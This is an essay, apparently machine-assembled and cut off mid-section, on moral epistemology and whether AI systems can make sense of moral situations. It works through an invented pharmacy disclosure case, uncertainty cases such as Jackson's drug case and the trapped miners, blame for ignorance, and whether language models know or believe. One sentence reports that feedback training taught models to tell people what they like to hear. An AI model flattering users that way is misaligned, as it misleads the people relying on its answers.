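# Can machines make sense of moral and contextual information as humans do? The role of epistemology

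## What does it mean to make sense of a moral situation?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, justified belief and understanding. Moral epistemology studies how people can know that an act is right or wrong, and what would justify them in believing it. For most of its history, the field dealt only with humans. AI systems now answer moral questions, and some make decisions that affect people, so philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether a machine can make sense of a moral situation as a person does. The answer depends on what making sense of a situation involves.

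In an invented case, a pharmacy assistant, human or machine, answers the telephone. The caller gives a woman's name, says he is her husband, and asks what medicine she collects each month. The assistant can tell him or not.

Telling the woman's husband is helpful if she is in bed with flu, has sent him for her tablets, and told the pharmacy last week that it may talk to him. If she never agreed and the medicine is an ordinary one for hay fever, telling him does little harm, but it is rude to her because the news was hers to give. If she is afraid of him and the medicine is a contraceptive she takes in secret, the same words in the same friendly tone put her in danger. If the caller is actually a former partner who is looking for her, even a polite refusal may reveal that she is a customer of this branch. And if she has collapsed and the caller is passing on a paramedic's question, it is dangerous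 not to answer.

These versions differ only in who is calling, what she said last week and what the drug does. These are non-moral facts, meaning that they can be stated without moral words. Some non-moral facts are also moral considerations, because they count morally for or against telling him. Context is the circumstances, relationships and expectations that determine which considerations apply and how much they count. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives an everyday example. People disapprove of lying to a spouse, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes a lie no better or worse. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) apply the same idea to AI systems, requiring that a system's verdict stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation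 do, and that it be sensitive to changes in them. Applying this requirement takes a prior view about which features are morally relevant.

### Four steps from the facts to the act

Someone who handles the call well gets the facts, sees which of them matter, weighs those, and acts on the result. The facts include who the caller is and whatever the woman has agreed to. Seeing which facts matter is a separate task, since her file may hold forty entries, and perhaps only one, a request for plain bags, suggests trouble at home. The person handling the call then has to weigh the caller's convenience against her safety and respond in words that do not give her away.

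Moral sensitivity is the skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as picking out those features from noisy, unfiltered information, and treats noticing that information is missing as a separate ability. The psychologist James Rest had earlier made moral sensitivity one of four components of moral action, alongside moral judgment, moral motivation and moral character. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews attempts to measure moral sensitivity and begins with a failure at the car maker Ford, whose Pinto had a petrol tank that ruptured in rear-end collisions at more than 30 miles per hour. A recall coordinator looked at the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern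 for people's well-being had woken him at night when he started the job but had faded over time. He had the facts, but it is hard to tell from outside whether he no longer saw the deaths as a reason to act or saw the reason and gave it too little weight.

Skill at one step does not guarantee skill at another. Jordan reports that dental students' scores on sensitivity and judgment correlated at 0.51 among first-year students, but at only 0.24 among third-year students, which was not statistically significant. Moral judgment explains only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behaviour. Rest and his colleagues also warned that the components follow no fixed order. In the pharmacy, for example, an assistant may feel uneasy about a caller's tone before looking for facts.

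In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning into four abilities. These overlap with Rest's components and with the five dimensions on which Kilov and colleagues score language models.

| Step | Rest's components, from Jordan | Kilov and colleagues | Zhu and Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts | No separate component | Recognising gaps in the information | No separate ability |
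| Seeing which facts matter | Moral sensitivity | Identifying relevant features; saying why they matter | Identifying relevant facts; turning them into moral considerations |
| Weighing them | Moral judgment | Weighting the features; reaching an overall judgment | Weighing considerations that conflict; recommending an action |
| Acting on the result | Moral motivation and moral character | No separate dimension | No separate ability |

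Both lists for language models end in a judgment or a recommendation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a broader taxonomy of such models' skills, also covers action. It distinguishes judging a case, standing by the judgment under stress, and carrying it out against opposition. The pharmacy needs all three, because a system that explains very well why prescriptions are private could still read a prescription out to a caller who insists.

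### Knowledge and understanding

On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. The assistant knows that the woman agreed if she did agree, it believes that she did, and it has suitable grounds for believing it. A true belief without such grounds is not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a man who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and who does not know it even if the coin does land tails.

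Cases named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier suggest that even all three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and concludes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot copy, but a real dog lies hidden a few feet away. His belief is true and most epistemologists would call it justified, but it is true by luck, so he does not seem to know. Similarly, the pharmacy assistant might rely on a consent note that belongs to another customer of the same name, when the right woman did give her consent to a colleague that morning. No account of what else knowledge needs has won wide acceptance. A working definition is true belief with suitable justification, where "suitable" must exclude such luck.

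Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends on states internal to the believer, such as their evidence. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. David Copp, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, is a reliabilist about morality. He points out that people reliably recognise dollar bills while knowing little about the economic and political conditions that make a piece of paper a dollar bill. Moral sensitivity, as he uses the term, works the same way. It combines a tendency to notice relevant features, a reliable tendency to draw correct moral conclusions from them, and a reliable tendency to be moved accordingly. A machine might meet the reliabilist standard without being able to explain its grounds, provided it has beliefs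 at all. For internalists, its justification would depend on its inner states, which are much harder to inspect than its record of right answers.

Moral knowledge is knowing that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Non-moral facts do not seem to settle every moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that two people can agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value and still disagree about whether it is ever justified. The entry takes moral knowledge to be, roughly, justified true moral belief, but A. J. Ayer's view challenges that assumption. He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the person stole the money, and adds the speaker's disapproval. If he was right, neither humans nor machines have moral knowledge. People who share Ayer's view can still call some moral attitudes more reasonable than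 others, so they could compare the moral attitudes of people and machines instead of their beliefs.

Moral understanding is grasping why something is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that knowledge can come in isolated pieces. A person can learn that it is raining by opening their eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves connecting facts, such as connecting spilled coffee with the knee that knocked the table. A new assistant at the pharmacy may know from the manager, whom she has good reason to trust, that telling the husband would be wrong. She understands why once she connects the warning with the woman's fear and with what the husband might do. She can then see for herself that sending a reminder to the couple's shared telephone would be wrong for the same reason. The philosopher Alison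 Hills makes this kind of ability central to moral understanding.

Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) found that philosophers of science broadly agreed that it is, while nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about the question disagreed. He sided with the philosophers of science, arguing that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge in Gettier's cases.

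### Performance and competence

Moral performance is producing morally acceptable answers or actions, however they are produced. Moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Imagine a telephone line that refuses every caller. It protects the frightened woman, and its performance in her case may be faultless. But its response was right much as James was right about the dog, since her fear had nothing to do with the refusal and the paramedic would have been refused too.

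Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote a paper on this distinction in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. He told UAB Reporter that recent studies had found that many ordinary people preferred an AI system's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, and that some researchers had then credited the systems with moral expertise. May objects that expertise requires more than plausible advice. The preferences are evidence about the systems' performance but don't show what produced the answers.

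When a person gives a good answer, we can often fairly infer that they are a competent adviser, because competence usually explains good answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against making the same inference about AI systems, whose apt output may come from mechanisms that do not support it, and describes as contested whether the term "moral competence" suits them at all. A system can learn to imitate good answers, and we may not be able to detect the imitation from the answers alone.

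### Language models and written rules

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Given the words of the telephone call, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. In one common form of further training, people judge the model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more probable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* credits this method with bringing models' output closer to human values, but notes that it has also taught them to tell people what they like to hear. Developers can also use written principles in training. *Governing AI through character*, which examines the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, describes how this process reduces disputed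 moral language to a portable principle, a label or a score that training can use to rank examples.

A program that follows written moral rules works differently. Its programmer might write a rule that it may name a medicine only to callers on the customer's consent list. Anyone can read this rule and foresee its mistakes. The program will turn the paramedic away, and it will tell the feared husband if his wife put him on the list under pressure. A language model has no such rule to read or correct. It can respond to a detail that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can look up which detail affected its answer. Zhu and Lazar recall that until recently many people thought machines would need a hand-coded moral theory, a way to learn values from human choices, or an equivalent of human moral learning. Training on internet text and human feedback produced a good deal of moral reasoning without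 any of these, though researchers dispute how good it is. *Limitations of Computational Morality* finds limits in every approach, rule-based or neural, and argues that we must settle what moral competence is before we can say whether AI could improve people morally.

### Two claims about knowledge

The comparison between people and machines depends on the claims that ethical decisions are based on what agents know and that moral understanding requires more than knowledge.

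An old view of motivation lends support to the claim about decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a desire for food doesn't move someone to eat until they believe that something in front of them is food. Similarly, an assistant who wants to protect the woman can do little without some belief about who is calling, and a false belief may lead a well-meaning assistant to harm her. The case of the new assistant who has only her manager's word makes the claim about understanding appealing. She knows that telling the husband would be wrong, and she acts well, but she still seems to be missing something.

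A machine might do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. A system with complete records and a dependable stock of correct verdicts makes good decisions based on knowledge, yet it may be unable to see what else the woman's fear rules out, such as sending a reminder to the shared telephone. Another system might grasp why her fear would outweigh her husband's convenience, and be able to apply that reason to new cases, but have only a voice to go on. It understands why it is wrong to tell a husband whose wife fears him, but does not know whether this woman fears hers. Better records would solve this second system's problem but not the first's, because the first already has the records and cannot see why they matter. However, if moral understanding is only a richer sort of knowledge, a machine that knew enough, including the reasons, would have that understanding too.

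Whether a machine can make sense of a moral situation is a different question from whether it can deserve blame or be wronged. Blaming the pharmacy's system for a disclosure assumes that the system is responsible for what it does, but the better target may be the pharmacy that installed it. People can wrong the system only if its interests count morally, and on many views that requires phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. It does not require moral competence, since people can wrong a baby who has none. May also separates moral competence from moral status in UAB Reporter. He does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, and he considers it unsettled when, if ever, such systems might gain moral status.

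## How far does right action depend on what the agent knows?

A short argument supports the claim that ethical decisions rest on what agents know:

1. Which act is right depends on features of the situation.
2. Only features that an agent knows about, or has evidence of, can guide the agent's decision.
3. Those features guide the agent towards the right act only if the agent also knows which norms apply to them.
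4. So ethical decision rests on knowledge of facts and of norms.

The pharmacy calls illustrate the premises. Whether it was right to name the medicine depended on who was calling and what the woman had agreed to. Her fear of her husband could not affect the assistant's answer if there was no hint of it in her file or the call. And an assistant who knew about her fear but saw nothing wrong with endangering a customer would have no reason to answer differently.

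Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion from an example. She takes it as known that Facebook sold its users' data to third parties without anonymising it. Such sales make it possible to manipulate people and use them as instruments, which is generally wrong to do intentionally. Together, the fact and the norm count against continuing to use Facebook. Spiegel infers that ethical action requires knowledge of facts and norms. Her example shows how knowledge can support an ethical decision, but showing that every ethical decision requires it would take a further argument. Spiegel calls the knowledge in this case relatively certain, and asks what happens when nobody can be sure whether ethically important data are true.

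She also discusses a case in which a machine has the norms but lacks the facts it needs to apply them. The roboticist Ron Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a control module that would make war robots follow the law of war. That law protects civilians but permits attacks on those who take part in hostilities. Before the robot can apply either rule, it has to classify the person in front of it. It cannot do this from the rules alone, even if they are complete, and fighters might not be in uniform.

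The idea that agents need particular facts as well as general rules goes back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book III, chapter 1, he lists what a person may be ignorant of when acting: who is acting, what they are doing, whom or what it affects, which instrument they are using, what it will bring about, and how they are doing it, such as gently or violently. Someone might give a patient a drink to save his life and kill him with it. Aristotle holds that a person who acts because of such ignorance does not act voluntarily, and acts involuntarily if they regret it afterwards. He does not excuse people who are ignorant of what they ought to do, since he thinks that ignorance makes people bad, or drunk people, who act in ignorance but because of the drink. The passage is about praise and blame, so it does not settle whether giving the fatal drink was wrong.

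### Jackson's drug case

Premise 2 mentions evidence as well as knowledge because agents often have to act before they know the decisive fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces the subject with such a case, which the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

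Jill can compare her options using expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that partial relief is worth 90, a full cure 100 and John's death −1000 and, for simplicity, that drug A is sure to bring partial relief.

| Option | If B is the cure (probability 0.5) | If C is the cure (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
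|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |
| A free, reliable test, then the cure | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the test, Jill should give drug A. A is the best choice as long as the bad outcome is worth less than 80, so the exact value assigned to death doesn't matter. The encyclopedia entry sets it at only −100, which gives B and C an expected value of 0, still less than A's. If death is set at −1000, B is better than A only if Jill is more than 99 percent sure that B is the cure.

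The case is important because Jill knows that drug A is not the best treatment, since either B or C is certainly better. A natural rule for acting under uncertainty is to do whatever is most likely to be best. Under that rule she would choose B or C, which each have an even chance of being best, and reject A because it has no chance. The rule goes wrong because it leaves out how bad an option would be if it turned out not to be best.

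An agent can have a duty to find out more before acting. As the last row of the table shows, the expected value of treating John rises from 90 to 100 if a laboratory can identify the cure at no cost and without delay. Jill should then order the test. If she prescribed drug A without ordering it, she would fail her patient, although the same prescription would have been right if no test existed.

The duty does not extend to a test that causes John more than 10 units' worth of pain, or to a painless test that identifies the cure correctly only 95 times in 100. If Jill followed the second test's result, the expected value would be 95 minus 50, or 45, which is less than that of drug A. She would therefore give drug A whatever the result, and the test would make no difference to John. More information helps a decision only when it could change what the agent does, and when a mistake would be fatal,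 the information has to be very reliable to do that.

### The trapped miners

Parfit's draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) describes a similar case, derived from a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Floodwater is rising around ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with even odds. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Either of the first two gates would save only five people on average, so the rescuers ought to close the third, even though they can be certain that another gate would have saved one more life. Every outcome here is a number of lives, so the answer does not depend on how anyone compares a rash with a death.

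The miners also expose a problem in the way people reason from facts to duties. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, use, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns one miner. The rescuers should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most reasonable moral theories to agree, including those that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. But while the rescuers are thinking it over, they would also accept these statements:

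- If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
- If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
- The miners are either in shaft A or in shaft B.

It seems to follow that they ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the conclusion that they should block neither. Many moral rules, like the first two statements, have the form "if this is the situation, do that." The case suggests that agents could have the right rule for every situation and still lack an answer when they do not know which situation they are in.

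The philosophers Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer argue that even certain knowledge of what one ought to do, given all the facts, can be a bad guide to action. If the rescuers ought, given all the facts, to block shaft A or ought to block shaft B, then it seems that they ought to block a shaft, since either act is a way of doing so. They could know this for certain, yet it would be reckless to act on it. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the step from the specific act to the general one, because the rescuers might block the wrong shaft, and it is certainly not true that they ought to do something that would kill everyone. If this reply is right, the rescuers never knew that they ought to block a shaft.

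### All the facts or the available evidence?

These cases involve two kinds of "ought". The fact-relative ought concerns what an agent should do given all the facts, known or not. In this sense, Jill ought to give whichever of drugs B and C is the cure. The evidence-relative ought concerns what an agent should do given the evidence available to them. In this sense, Jill ought to give drug A.

Some philosophers accept both senses of "ought" and see no conflict between them. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, explains why many others are not satisfied. Jill may know that she ought to give drug A in one sense and ought not to in the other. But she has to write one prescription, and to finish deliberating she needs to know what she ought to do, full stop. Philosophers disagree about which sense of "ought" answers that question.

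G. E. Moore held in his *Ethics* (1912) that the right act is the one with the best actual results, so an agent's knowledge affects whether the agent finds the right act, but not which act is right. Defenders of this view separate wrongness from blame to explain why nobody would condemn Jill for giving drug A. In Parfit's example, Hitler's parents acted wrongly in the fact-relative sense when they had a child, because it would have been wrong to do so if they had known what would follow. But they could not have known, and calling their act wrong in this sense does not imply that they were to blame.

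Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that this leaves Jill without guidance. Everyone agrees that giving drug A is the only reasonable thing to do, but a verdict about blame does not help her work that out. Moore also thought that people can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this cannot help the rescuers, who are certain that leaving both shafts open is not best. They also doubt it in ordinary cases. Suppose a driver approaches a blind crossing and there is very probably no car coming. Speeding through is very probably the best act in light of all the facts, but she would not be justified in saying that she ought to do it. She might be if the only hazard were a muddy puddle, with the same odds. The two cases differ in how bad the unlikely outcome would be, which a ranking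 of acts from best to worst does not show.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman argues that right action depends on the agent's evidence. He relies on the idea of a conscientious person, who does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug A, though she knows that it is not the best drug. If the fact-relative view were true, she would be deliberately doing wrong. Since she is not, Zimmerman concludes that the view is false.

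Zimmerman also separates evidence from belief. In a variant described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Living with Uncertainty*, drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the available evidence favours C. On Zimmerman's view, Jill ought to choose C. Kiesewetter gives a reason to prefer evidence to belief: if obligations depended on belief, people could escape them by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. Zimmerman later argues, according to the same journal's review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, that people ought to choose their "best bet", which is often but not always the act with the highest expected value.

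Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends the fact-relative view. In one example, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen is standing by the light switch. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will only turn on the light, but someone has wired it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. On the fact-relative view, it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, though she would not be to blame. She might even deserve blame for not flipping it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help for no reason. Graham thinks that blameless wrongdoing is common. A man who takes a stranger's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like his own violates the owner's right to it, but the owner has no cause for indignation.

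Graham also replies to Zimmerman's argument about Jill, and *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith, 2022) reports and criticises his reply. Graham argues that some wrongs are more serious than others. It is wrong to leave John partly cured, but it is far worse to kill him, so a conscientious person may knowingly commit the lesser wrong to avoid risking the greater one. Smith answers that a theory about what is right given all the facts contains no instructions about risk, so Graham has to get them elsewhere, from the theory of rational choice. On his account, "Jill ought to give the safe drug" means that giving it is the rational way to pursue a conscientious person's goals.

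Smith finds this unconvincing because Jill morally ought to give the safe drug even if she does not care about morality at all. Graham's later version refers to the goals Jill ideally ought to have, but these must be moral goals, so the advice still looks like moral advice. Smith prefers a moral theory with two levels. The upper level states what is right given the facts, and the lower level supplies guides for people who don't know enough to apply the upper one. "Maximise expected value" is one such guide, but Smith wants several, because few people can estimate expected values. The philosopher Fred Feldman makes a related argument that utilitarians who turn to expected utility to make their theory practical do not succeed.

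Graham answers the objection about guidance with a comparison. A selfish person might become convinced that only pleasure and pain affect how well her life goes. Her theory is about facts, not evidence, but she can combine it with a sensible theory of choice to make decisions under uncertainty. A conscientious person can do the same with a fact-relative theory of right and wrong. Someone might object that she is then using two theories, but Graham points out that nobody can apply any moral theory without also using logic. The comparison shows that a fact-relative theory can contribute to a decision, but the resulting verdict, "give drug A", is still not a verdict about what the agent ought to do in the fact-relative sense.

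Advice creates the main difficulty for the evidence-relative view. A rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open. A bystander who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" depended on the rescuer's evidence, she would be right and the bystander mistaken. Giving the two speakers different senses of "ought" does not help, because then they would not be disagreeing and the bystander's "No" would make no sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane add an adviser who does not know where the miners are but knows that if both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B. Blocking A is now the only choice that is sure to save nine, so she too says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Her "ought" fits neither the rescuer's evidence nor the full facts, on which one of the other two options would save all ten.

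Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that "ought" is relative to a body of information, and that the problem comes from modus ponens, the rule of logic that lets anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" and "P" infer "Q". They reject it as a general rule for "ought" statements, but argue that most everyday uses of it are still legitimate. The rescuers ought to block shaft A once they learn that the miners are in it, but the miners' being there is not enough on its own. Other philosophers would rather keep the rule. The debate continues in Caso's (2025) *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, which starts from the dependence of "ought" on information and offers another account of what the word means in deliberation.

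Kiesewetter defends the evidence-relative view by arguing that what an agent ought to do may change over time, as when an adviser gives them new evidence. He also has to explain why anyone would look for new evidence if the evidence they already have settles what they ought to do. Part of the answer may be that looking for evidence is itself an option. In the table for Jill, ordering the test is the best option on her present evidence.

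The dispute therefore weakens the knowledge argument less than one might expect. Moore and Graham hold that ignorance cannot change which act is right, but even on their view people need evidence to find that act. On Zimmerman's view, the evidence also helps determine which act is right. Parfit observes that people making a decision cannot aim at the truth instead of at what they have reason to believe, because they cannot yet tell the two apart.

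### When ignorance excuses

Knowledge also affects whether people deserve blame for what they do. In *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, Robichaud (2025) notes that philosophers neglected this epistemic condition on responsibility, which concerns when ignorance excuses people, until the past 25 years.

Gideon Rosen gave an influential answer in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). Suppose the pharmacy assistant names the woman's medicine to a caller because the woman's file contains a consent note, which the caller has forged. On Rosen's view, the assistant is to blame for the disclosure only if she is to blame for not knowing about the forgery. She is to blame for that only if it resulted from an earlier fault, such as skipping a check on the signature. If she skipped the check because she did not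 know it was required, the same question arises about that ignorance. She is to blame only if at some point she did something she knew she should not do. Outsiders can rarely tell whether someone has done this, so Rosen thinks people should rarely be confident when they blame. Zimmerman has argued for a similar conclusion.

Rosen applies this to moral ignorance too. In the ancient Near East, people generally took slavery for granted. A slaveholder there might have thought about his conduct as carefully as anyone around him without ever suspecting that owning people was wrong. Rosen argues that if he was not to blame for this ignorance, he was also not to blame for the terrible things he did because of it.

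Elizabeth Harman rejects this in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). A host who puts poison in a guest's coffee, believing that it is sugar, may care about the guest as much as anyone could, and he will be horrified when he learns what it was. The slaveholder knows that he is holding people by force and that they suffer. He is ignorant only of the fact that this is wrong, and his conduct shows that he does not care enough about them. Harman argues that this lack of concern makes him blameworthy, whether or not it results from an earlier decision to do wrong. She also holds that people can be to blame for their moral beliefs, even if they formed them with care.

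This explains why factual and moral ignorance might differ, and it fits Aristotle's refusal to excuse people who do not know what they ought to do. Rosen's defenders can answer that it is unfair to expect the slaveholder to see through everything his society taught him. Harman can accept that his upbringing explains his lack of concern without accepting that it excuses him. Her account is more convincing when the agent knows the facts, but many cases are mixed. If the slaveholder also believed that his slaves felt little pain, he was wrong about a non-moral fact, and his indifference may have kept him from checking it. We cannot then excuse his ignorance as factual without first asking why he was ignorant.

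### Uncertainty about moral principles

Jill knew what mattered in her case and was uncertain only about the drugs, but people can also be uncertain about moral principles. One proposal treats this uncertainty in the same way. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To find an act's expected choiceworthiness, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results.

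A person might be 80 percent confident that killing animals for food is harmless and 20 percent confident that it is a grave wrong. If eating meat has a value of 1 on the first view and −100 on the second, and eating vegetables has a value of 0 on both, then eating meat has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.8 − 20, or −19.2. She should therefore eat the vegetables, even though she thinks eating meat is probably permissible.

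The calculation puts two moral theories on one scale, and it is hard to say what would justify the numbers. If the second view made eating meat a million times worse than the first view made it good, even a tiny probability that the second view was true would be enough to decide against eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the way unlikely but very serious considerations can dominate a decision among the unsolved problems, and describes it as unclear how, if at all, to extend expected utility theory to morality itself. Harman rejects the approach in a later paper, *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015). She sees no reason why half believing a false moral view should change what a person ought to do if fully believing it does not excuse them.

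Moral uncertainty also poses a problem for Zimmerman's argument against the fact-relative view. Someone might have three options. On one moral theory, the first is strongly favoured and the second is monstrous, while on a rival theory the reverse is true. On both theories, the third is slightly wrong. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* argues that a morally conscientious person in this position can rationally choose the third option, even though it is guaranteed to be wrong. If so, Zimmerman cannot assume that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong, and his argument needs another premise.

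### Is knowledge what the argument needs?

Even if agents need knowledge to guide them, it may not be enough to make them act well. Jill may know that she ought to order the test but go home early instead. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Kiesewetter cites the common view that it is irrational not to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. But people are sometimes irrational in this way, and Rosen's theory of blame depends on it. Knowing why an act is wrong may be more than knowing that it is wrong, but it would not rule out weakness of will either.

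Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, gives a more theoretical reason to doubt that knowledge settles what to do. Two communities might use different moral vocabularies. In one, the word that guides people's actions applies to killing one person to save five, while in the other the corresponding word applies to letting the five die. Even if both communities knew everything about what each word applies to, they would still disagree about whether to kill the one. A defender of the knowledge argument can reply that only one of the words expresses what people really ought to do, but an agent who learned this would still have to act on it.

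It is also doubtful whether knowledge is necessary. If Chen were lazy and left the switch alone, she would do what she ought to do given all the facts, while knowing nothing about the bomb. This is consistent with the argument, because nothing about the bomb guided her. A harder case, which both Kiesewetter and Fox discuss, is a doctor who has to choose between two pills. After careful research, she has clear evidence that one pill is the cure and the other is lethal, but the reverse is true. Her decision rests on a belief that is justified but false, so she does not know that the first pill cures. Given her evidence, it would still be irresponsible to prescribe the other one.

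A true belief can also fall short of knowledge. The pharmacy assistant who relied on a namesake's consent note had a true and justified belief that the woman had agreed, but did not know it. The assistant's decision to speak to the husband seems no less reasonable than it would have been with the right note. Similarly, in Spiegel's example, people left Facebook because of credible reports that it sold its users' data, which Facebook has long denied. If the denial is true, they did not know that it sold the data, but their decision was no less ethical.

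One way to defend the word "knowledge" is to apply it to the agent's evidence. Jill does not know which drug cures, but she does know that the odds are even and that one of the drugs is lethal. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that a person's evidence consists of exactly what that person knows. If he is right, a belief based on evidence is always based on knowledge of something, though not necessarily of the fact that matters most. On other accounts, evidence does not have to be knowledge. As far as the facts are concerned, then, the argument requires only justified belief, and a machine would meet this requirement if it could have justified beliefs, even without knowledge.

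Moral norms are harder to treat this way. If Rosen is right, a justified belief about what is permissible protects the slaveholder from blame, just as a justified belief about the pills protects the doctor. If Harman is right, it does not, because the slaveholder can reason carefully and still care too little about the people he owns. To avoid blame, he would have to be right about what matters and care about it, whereas the doctor's belief about the pills only has to be justified, even if it is false.

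## What could a machine know about a situation, and how could it tell that facts are missing?

To decide as a careful person does, a machine would need at least justified beliefs about the facts, and philosophers disagree about whether any machine has beliefs. Suppose a caller reads the name desogestrel from a packet and asks a pharmacy's language model what the drug is for. The model correctly answers that it is a contraceptive. Whether the model knows this depends partly on what knowledge requires and partly on what happens inside the model.

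### When is a true answer knowledge?

By the reliabilist standard, the model's answer is justified if the process that produced it nearly always gives true answers about common medicines. But it is hard to say which process to assess. The same model may be excellent on common medicines, poor on rare ones and worse still when the caller misspells the name, so its reliability depends on how broadly we describe the process. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It also applies to human eyesight, which is less reliable at dusk than at noon, but people have long experience of judging when to trust their eyes.

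Internalists would want the model to have grounds for its answer that are available from its own point of view. When asked for a reason, the model may say that desogestrel is a synthetic hormone that prevents ovulation. That is a good reason, but the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and the explanation may not describe what led to it. The model more plausibly has grounds if it works from the medicine's leaflet and would have answered differently had the leaflet been different. Many internalists would still object that a ground must be something the believer is aware of or could become aware of, and nobody has shown that a language model is aware of anything.

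Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge is success that comes from the knower's own ability. Ernest Sosa compares it to archery. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second happens to blow it back, the archer shot well and hit the target, but did not hit it because she shot well. A model that answered "contraceptive" only because many callers ask about contraceptives would be similarly lucky. If it drew on what it had learned about desogestrel, the success looks more like its own. A critic could say that the credit belongs to the pharmacologists who wrote the training texts, but if relying on other people's competence rules out knowledge, people know much less than they think. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago gets directions from a passer-by and comes to know the way, mostly through the passer-by's competence.

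Robert Nozick held that knowledge requires a belief that tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies these conditions to a soldier in a tank. An enemy has replaced her data feed with a false one that shows civilians in front of her target. By coincidence, civilians really are there, so her belief is true, and the feed's good record justifies it. She still does not know that they are there, because the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

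A language model does fairly well by this standard on desogestrel. If the drug had been a treatment for hay fever, the model's training texts would have described it as one, and its answer would probably have been different. The model does badly on whether the woman agreed last week that the pharmacy could talk to her husband, because nothing in its training depends on that. It needs access to her file, and even then its answers track the truth only as well as the file does.

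Researchers often speak of what a language model "knows" without choosing a definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models and found inconsistencies and gaps in how research on language processing uses the concept.

### Does a language model believe what it says?

Each of these accounts applies only to beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. On one view, interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

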